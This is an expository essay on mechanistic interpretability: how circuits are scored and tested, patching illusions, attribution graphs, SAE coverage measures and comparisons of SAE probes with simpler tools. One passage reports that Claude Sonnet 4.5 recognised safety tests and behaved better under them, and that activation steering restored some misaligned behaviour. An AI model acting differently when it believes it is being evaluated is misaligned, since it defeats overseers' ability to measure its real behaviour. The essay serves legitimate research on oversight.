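A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 2 and 5. Averaging the differences first gives 3.5/4, or 88%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 71%, which average 136%. In the actual tests, the circuit's scores also varied greatly between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. An average near 100% can therefore hide many cases in which the circuit does not behave like the model.

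Some of these choices have a right answer; for instance, a circuit made of connections should be tested on its connections. Others depend on what one wants to explain. Miller and colleagues show why with a tiny network that a compiler had built from a written program, so they knew its correct circuit. The network calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it looks essential when its activation is set to zero, because that destroys the position information.

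Both results are correct because the tests involve different tasks. The network is given the positions in the first test but has to supply them in the second. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that replace activations with ones from other inputs. They compared the methods' output with the circuit implied by zeroing activations, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit implied by the methods' own type of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. A published circuit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, and two circuits for "the same" behaviour may explain different things.

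### Hypothesis tests of published circuits

A score of 87% also needs a standard to judge it by. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed three strict statistical tests for circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random input. In the independence test, the performance of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. In the minimality test, removing any connection in the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to it.

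The tests covered six circuits. Two came from compiled networks, so they were correct by construction. The other four came from trained models, one for each of these tasks: continuing a repeated sequence (induction), predicting the next variable name in a Python docstring, choosing a later year in "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" (greater-than), and the indirect-object task.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
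|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, the only ordinary language model in the set, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head mattered, but they tested heads instead of connections and could choose the K that made each head look most important.

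A circuit can fail a strict test and still be a good approximation. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had picked heads that happened to be active. The failures rule out the stronger claim that a circuit is the whole mechanism and the rest of the model is irrelevant to the task.

### Idle parts, constant signals and dormant paths

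The tests so far rely on the assumption that an intervention reveals what a part normally does, but this assumption may fail in several ways.

Redundancy makes important parts look unimportant. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two activations, and both equal the right answer. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. Some of these backup heads did quite different things in the intact model. Removing heads one at a time would miss both the name movers and their backups.

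The opposite mistake is to credit a part with information it does not carry. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B for the capitals of countries and picked the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions, so the demonstration was a success by the usual standards. But when Yavuz gave the neurons their activations from a question about a different country, the answer hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about any particular capital.

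Patching can even create an effect that is absent from the normal network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three activations and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third activation carries the signal. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Now patch a single direction, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is half disconnected and half dormant. Patching a direction replaces only the part of h that lies along it:

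h(new) = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

If x is 1 and the patch comes from a run with x = 5, then h is (1, 0, 1) and h′ is (5, 0, 5). The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is the same as if the patch had changed the third activation, which carries x, from 1 to 5, but that activation is still 1. The output changed because the difference between the runs in the first activation, which is disconnected from the output, led the patch to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

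Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in the indirect-object task. They trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching it would make the model act as if the two names were swapped. Patching this direction cut the logit difference by 47%, although patching the entire layer did not cut it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect dropped to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream, at a point where, according to the circuit, the model stores the order of the names. Patching this direction cut the logit difference by 141%, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit on average, and the cut was still 128% after the same removal. Knowing the circuit helped them distinguish a plausible result from a suspicious one.

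In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that the patch reveals a fact about how the network's activations are arranged, and that the toy network can be read as storing x in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could redraw the toy network's axes to make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. Wu and colleagues also consider the real-model example weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a circuit often share a signal, so half the effect from one direction is a lot.

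The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction can be used to control the model even if the model doesn't normally use it. But a successful patch is weak evidence of how the model normally finds the answer until other tests show that the direction matters without intervention.

The strength of an intervention matters too. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied patches that switch a model from "is" to "are" by changing a fixed group of SAE latents. Different methods of calculating how strongly each latent is present produce slightly different patches, even with the same dictionary. A fair comparison should use patches of equal strength, which could mean patches of the same length or patches that change the model's predictions by the same total amount.

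In Llama 3.1 8B, the standard patch changed the answer on 175 of 304 inputs. An alternative patch of the same length failed on 11 of those 175. When it was scaled instead to match the standard patch's total effect on the model's predictions, it failed on none. A researcher could therefore report that the two patches agree or disagree, depending on how strength is defined. Zhang and colleagues do not present either definition as correct. Matching total effects requires looking at the outcome on the input being tested. Matching lengths token by token worked better on a small set of sentences about "himself" and "herself". They also stress that agreement with the standard patch does not show that either patch is faithful to the model.

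### How many circuits fit

More than one explanation might get perfect scores on every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

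Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate that fitted all its activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, over 45,000 in total. Starting from the algorithm did not produce a unique explanation either. They tested just two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with 100% accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

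As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

A catalogue could therefore count 85 circuits for one behaviour of one network, each with a perfect score. There are three main replies.

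Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the view that explanations do not need to be unique, and that one is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but always make the same predictions. But the 45,000 interpretations of the XOR network were only guaranteed to make the same predictions on the inputs that the researchers used. Two interpretations that assign different roles to a neuron may well lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone changed that neuron.

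Another reply is that logic gates are too simple. A network can do a trivial task in many ways, and a large model may have fewer ways to do its task. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who believes this has to show why the problem would disappear in larger models. Yavuz's results suggest that it does not, at least for groups of neurons. Goodfire had reported that Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", and that removing 18 particular neurons changes the answer to "Simba", the intermediate step in the reasoning. Yavuz produced the same kind of shift with 12 neurons in three smaller models and then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the 12 neurons changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was more common when the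 model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz calls that finding exploratory.

The third reply is that circuits with different parts may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, which could be mistaken for separate mechanisms, but circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks that used two mechanisms, and the same tests distinguished the two.

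They also found that a common way of scoring circuits had hidden the differences. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's parts, including connections outside the circuit. Keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Their 15 circuits per model turned out to be about one mechanism, which makes non-uniqueness less worrying for understanding but makes circuit counts less reliable. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which the circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing before they can say how many mechanisms they have found.

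### Attribution graphs

Researchers spent months tracing the circuits in GPT-2, a small, old model. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published circuits that they had traced largely automatically in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. These attribution graphs are also the most ambitious attempt so far to build explanations out of catalogued latents.

The researchers first trained a dictionary of 30 million latents to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. For a given prompt, they put the dictionary in place of the MLPs, held each attention head's choice of tokens fixed and added an error term for whatever the dictionary missed. After these changes, the influence of one latent on another is a simple product:

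influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight covers every route from s to t that does not pass through another latent. The researchers then dropped the weak connections and grouped similar latents by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from latents about Dallas to latents about Texas, which combined with latents about capitals to promote "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model with the dictionary in it, and the real model might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Activating latents for other places produced those places' capitals. This is effectively an interchange intervention, and it supports the claim that the model identifies the state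 first and then its capital.

They did the same for the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The graph contained latents for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed those latents, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit".

These experiments verified particular steps, each of which connected several latents into something that predicted a new output. The third premise therefore holds in some cases. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The interventions also did not show that a graph was complete. One gap is that the method fixes where the attention heads attend, so a graph omits the reasons they attend there. In the indirect-object task, the main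 step is that the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and an attribution graph would not explain that step.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside it held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

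One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first layer. One is active on any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The circuit did the task when the researchers ablated the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

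Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and they made the model fail this way. As with the second "Mary" in the indirect-object task, researchers predicted this mistake from the mechanism.

These are probably the most complete explanations of behaviour in any language model trained on real text. The tests still share some of the limits that Miller and colleagues described, since holding other parts at their average leaves constant signals in place, and a circuit may depend on them. The larger limit is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so the method only explains small models built for this purpose.

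## How much of a network has been explained

OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit explains one behaviour of one small model. Measuring how much of a large model has been explained is harder, because the fraction depends on the denominator. Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's of less than 0.01% use different denominators. The fourth premise, that the entries cover enough of the network, therefore needs a stated denominator.

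### Cammarata's essay

Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis. It begins with a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in Inception v1 in 2019, which introduced many researchers to superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now says that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require. *Media Monitor* reports that he now explains the neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape common to both.

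Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. He also retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is better evidence than a new reading of old examples, because only the architecture changed, although "easy to interpret" is still a judgement. In another experiment, summarised in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), he forced layers to work with very few neurons. Under superposition, neurons should mix more unrelated concepts when there are fewer of them, but these stayed interpretable.

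The 90% comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The neuron poles with one main job often had small related offshoots, and another 7% of poles had two related jobs. Researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Africa describes these as arbitrary mixtures, but some may have a single job that nobody has recognised. Cammarata also looked more closely at some fairly small samples of neurons, counting only strong activations, and put the share that were not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

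These figures are far higher than earlier ones. By the most generous measure in OpenAI's 2023 project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. But the models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so nobody can tell from the totals how much each contributed to the rise.

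### What Goodfire's pruning test measured

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues reports more detailed tests, including the ablation that raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer's neurons form groups called experts and each token goes to only a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total, and the researchers kept only the 320 strongest activations.

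Researchers can therefore ignore most activations on any one token without losing much accuracy, but they can't ignore most neurons altogether, because the strongest 320 differ from token to token. Explaining a single prediction would still require accounting for 320 neurons in every layer, plus the always-on block that the test didn't change.

Other models need a larger share. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models against the same 2.9% limit. In Gemma 3, which has no separate experts, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%.

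Tigges and colleagues then tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to replace the neurons themselves. They removed a neuron's activations, which raised the loss, and put back activations that a language model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the increase in loss that could be reversed. This test is more demanding than OpenAI's correlation score because it measures only how a simulation affects the network's predictions. Language models could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

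Another result is easier to misread. A judge given a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, and most neurons seldom fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right on 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100, but would also wrongly pick 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

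Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that descriptions are more precise for stronger activations, which the model depends on most. Their results support the first premise much better than the labels of 2023 did. But they replaced neurons to test those neurons' descriptions, and someone with every description might still be unable to predict what the model would write.

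### Objections and replies

Several researchers thought readers had concluded too much from the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thought Cammarata was stretching the word "readable" too far.

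Potts's first complaint is weaker now that Goodfire has published measurements, which it did in November. His second still applies, because a neuron with a single function can be part of a computation that nobody understands. Cammarata partly agrees. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that his findings were not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

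The choice of texts is another difficulty. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want explanations mainly for new situations, where a model may do something unexpected. It proposes testing Goodfire's methods on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The concern is reasonable, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that a neuron's top examples change with the collection of text. But it is untested, and the descriptions may still be accurate on unusual texts.

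Even if every neuron has one job, other parts of the network may be harder to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects features to overlap in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that space is much scarcer in the residual stream. In Qwen3-32B, the stream carries information between 64 layers in 5,120 numbers, while each layer has 25,600 neurons. As further evidence about the neurons, Linsefors cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than neurons.

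### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so 3.3 million poles. If 90% of the poles have one main job, a catalogue of them would have about 2.9 million entries. The audit did not cover attention, which has just under a fifth of the model's weights.

Suppose someone counted connections instead. Any neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, so there are about 1.3 trillion pairs. A researcher who had accurately labelled every neuron and explained 100 million pairs would still have explained less than 0.01% of the connections. Hilton did not arrive at his estimate this way, and most of the pairs probably matter very little, but the example shows that the same findings can give both percentages.

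Neither denominator is obviously right. Dividing by the number of neurons ignores how they work together. Dividing by the number of connections treats a negligible connection as equal to one that determines the network's output, so the percentage could stay tiny even after someone had explained everything of interest. Hilton's "workings" is closer to what people want to know, but it has no agreed unit, so another expert could give a figure a hundred times as high without disagreeing about any experimental result.

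### From accurate labels to an explained behaviour

The number of labels that a behaviour depends on also affects how much a high percentage is worth. Suppose each label in a catalogue is right with probability 0.9, and an explanation of some behaviour needs 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So 90% of the labels would be right, but only 12% of such explanations would be free of errors. If 99% of the labels were right, the figure would be 82%. For a behaviour that needs 100 labels, about the size of the circuit for singular and plural verbs, the chance that all of them are right at 90% accuracy is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.003%. A longer catalogue with the same error rate would not improve any of these figures.

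The 12% figure may be too low because it assumes that errors are independent. Errors may instead cluster, for example in a few layers that are hard to label, leaving no errors in the labels for other behaviours. If the 20 labels are always right or wrong together, the probability is 90%. An explanation may also still work despite a few mistakes. If it tolerates up to two wrong labels, the probability rises to about 68%, even with independent errors. Networks do seem to tolerate changes to a few neurons, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many.

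The calculation may also be too optimistic. Labels could be wrong most often for the neurons that do the most complicated work, and people may mainly want explanations of behaviours that depend on those neurons. In that case, 0.9 would be too high. The calculation also assumes the third premise, that 20 correct labels add up to an explanation.

### What an SAE reconstruction loses

Researchers can measure coverage more directly with SAEs, because they can replace the network's real activations x with the reconstruction x̂. The rest of the computation then runs without whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

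The simplest measure is variance explained, which was at least 65% for Anthropic's three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. It gives most weight to large activations, but a small activation may matter more to the output.

Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.3 and 12. The dictionary then recovers (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2.0), or 97%, of the loss. The score is high largely because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction does better.

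A third measure is the amount of training compute that would produce a model with the same loss as the damaged one. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute spent on training. If that holds, then

equivalent compute / actual compute = (L_model / L_SAE)²⁰

In the example, (2.0/2.3)²⁰ is about 0.06, so the dictionary that recovers 97% of the loss reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with about 6% of the compute. Goodfire's pruning also looks less harmless on this scale, because a 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to training with about 56% of the compute. Both results are rough, because the exponent differs between models and later scaling curves include a floor below which the loss can't fall.

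Real dictionaries have done about as badly as the one in the example. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with its activations passed through the 16-million-latent dictionary, performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually cut the equivalent compute to less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the original. He pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE that missed half of a model's features, or even 90%, might raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

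Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, replied that he supported measuring the loss in terms of compute, and said that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers. He also wanted to measure how well people can explain when each latent is active. Nanda agreed in principle but thought it hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, so he usually reports the plain change in loss. He also expected SAEs to be useful even with poor reconstruction.

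Each of these figures is for a single dictionary in one layer. Tracing a circuit requires dictionaries in many layers, and their errors build up. When Anthropic replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model with dictionaries, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time.

### The part that dictionaries miss

The parts of a model's activations that SAEs miss tend to affect its predictions more than random noise would, which makes them harder to ignore. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 Small's activations with activations to which he had added random errors as large as the SAEs' own. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much.

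Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark then studied the errors, which they called dark matter. They found that a simple linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector. Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones, so the errors were not just due to chance in training. New SAEs trained on the half that a linear function could not predict did worse than those trained on the predictable half, and the unpredictable half appeared to contain fewer features that a larger SAE might find. It still caused a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions. If they are right, adding latents will recover some of what is missing, but part of it may need another method.

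Anthropic's researchers used the boroughs of London to estimate what their largest dictionary lacked. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the boroughs, but the dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the total also overstates how many were in use.

Most people want to know how much of a model's behaviour they could predict. To measure that, researchers would choose a set of changes to the input or the activations, have people predict the results from an explanation, and count the correct predictions. testingthewaters suggests checking whether the explanation is more informative than simply reading the prompt. This is a sensible baseline because people can often guess what a model will write without knowing anything about its neurons.

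| Measure | Denominator | A result | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a recognisable job | all neuron poles | about 90% in Qwen3-32B | how neurons combine, and what attention does |
| Variance explained | variation in a layer's activations | at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet | small activations with large effects |
| Loss recovered | damage from zeroing the layer | 97% in the worked example | serious damage to the model |
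| Equivalent training compute | compute used to train the model | roughly 10% for GPT-4 with its dictionary | which abilities are missing |
| Behaviours predicted | a chosen set of tests | no standard figure | tests that are easy or familiar |

### Compact proofs

Compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour, can be used to measure understanding without counting parts. Jason Gross and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2024, measured each proof's length by the computation needed to check it, and also measured how close the accuracy it guaranteed came to the network's actual accuracy.

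Their networks were one-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Someone who knows this can group similar inputs, work out which input in each group is hardest for the network, and check only that one, because if the network gets it right, it gets the rest of the group right too.

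Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Adding parts that don't improve the guarantee only makes the proof longer, so an explanation can't score well by being long.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which could raise or lower the output by 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and the total is 10. The proof's guarantee may be useless even though the explanation is nearly right.

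Later studies extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied it to networks that learn to combine permutations, for which two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations. Neither explanation gave a useful guarantee of accuracy, but a new one led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A proof can therefore help researchers choose between plausible explanations.

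Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied a network that adds numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. They found that its MLP approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. A label that described exactly when a single neuron fires could still fail to show this, because one rectangle has no particular meaning on its own.

### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, has a standard that does not require worst-case guarantees. Suppose someone wants to know a network's average output, such as its accuracy, over some set of inputs. The obvious method is to run it on a random sample. With n samples, the average squared error is

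error² = σ² / n

where σ² is the variance of the output. For a network with 90% accuracy, 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.3 percentage points. This requires no knowledge of how the network works.

A mechanistic estimate instead works out the average from the network's weights and structure, without running it on samples. Under ARC's matching sampling principle, given a good enough explanation of a network, such an estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. In the example, a mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as 10,000 runs should be off by no more than about 0.3 points. Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate can rest on the assumption that unexplained errors cancel unless there is a reason to think they don't.

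Sampling is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, 10,000 samples have only about a 1% chance of including a case. An estimate from the model's mechanism could in principle detect the risk without an example, but so far this has been hard to achieve in language models. In 2024 Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformers. Searching for inputs that produce the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's activations, though both were better than ordinary sampling.

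ARC has had more success with wide MLPs whose weights are random. Its researchers estimated the average output by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, which took less computation than sampling. Random weights make this easier because there are no learned mechanisms to find. The principle is much harder to satisfy for trained networks, where an estimate has to account for whatever was learned in training.

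In January 2026 Hilton published a set of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second largest of ten numbers. A complete catalogue of its neurons would have only 16 entries, but ARC's researchers had put substantial effort into the network and had not fully understood it. By this standard, an estimate below 0.01% for the best language models is not surprising. The standard is very strict, though, and people may be able to predict or control a good deal of what a network does long before they meet it.

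## Whether larger catalogues have proved useful

A catalogue could fall far short of ARC's standard and still be useful if it let people do a job better than they could with simpler tools that need fewer resources. In 2025 several teams directly compared catalogues with such tools. Their results are only indirect evidence about understanding, because people can control a system without understanding it, and their understanding of a system may have no practical use.

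Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are an example of control without much understanding. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but mainly because it had become much better at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and subtracted the difference as the model ran. Misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%, so the researchers had partly repaired the tests while knowing little about how the model recognised them.

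The circuit for indirect objects helped researchers predict when GPT-2 Small would confuse two names, but nobody has much practical need for that prediction. Even a catalogue whose entries are all true can be less useful than a simpler tool if the task doesn't require the catalogue's detail.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for two tasks that people had hoped SAEs would do well: detecting whether a text contains a concept, and steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so the catalogue had an entry for every concept in the test.

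One of the simpler methods is the difference in means. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept and calculates

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The dot product of v with a new activation h measures how strongly the concept is present, and v is also the steering vector. With an SAE, the researcher finds the latent labelled with the concept, then uses its strength fᵢ to detect the concept and its direction dᵢ to steer.

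For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. Any mark of 0 makes the whole score 0, as when a model repeats the name of a concept without answering the question.

These are average scores over two Gemma 2 models, with two layers tested in each:

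| Method | Needs labelled examples | Detection (guessing scores 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | no | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | yes | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs | yes | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | no | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | yes | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Prompting did far better than the SAE at both tasks, and it needs no labelled examples. The SAE's catalogue is also ready to use without them, which is an advantage over the difference in means, but not over prompting.

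The last two rows suggest that the catalogue's labels caused most of the trouble with detection. When the researchers chose a latent using examples instead of labels, the SAE nearly caught up. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.91.

Choosing a latent with examples did not improve steering, probably because a latent that detects a concept well may have a quite different effect on the output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues followed this up by keeping only the latents that had a clear effect on the output. Steering scores rose two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with some trained methods. The low score in AxBench is therefore partly due to how people choose entries from the catalogue. It is still a poor result for the catalogue as published, because most people would use the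 labels to find an entry.

AxBench also promotes its own method, ReFT-r1, but its comparison doesn't depend on that method, because two older methods, prompting and the difference in means, beat the SAE.

### Classifiers built from latents

Another hope was that latents would make better ingredients for classifiers. The standard tool is a linear probe, which calculates the probability of a property from the activations h:

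p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. In Gemma 2 9B, h contains 3,584 numbers, so a probe trained on a few dozen texts has far more weights than examples and can easily learn coincidental patterns in those texts. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to do this. If latents match the concepts a network uses, such a probe should do better when data are scarce or misleading.

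In February 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including linear probes, on 113 classification datasets. They made the task harder by giving the probes few training examples, making one class much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, or testing the probes on a different kind of text from their training data.

SAE probes did best on some datasets, but with this many datasets a method may do best on several by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every method in a toolkit and keeps whichever does best on held-out data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the toolkit would improve this practitioner's results on new data. They could not find a way of adding SAE probes that gave a consistent improvement.

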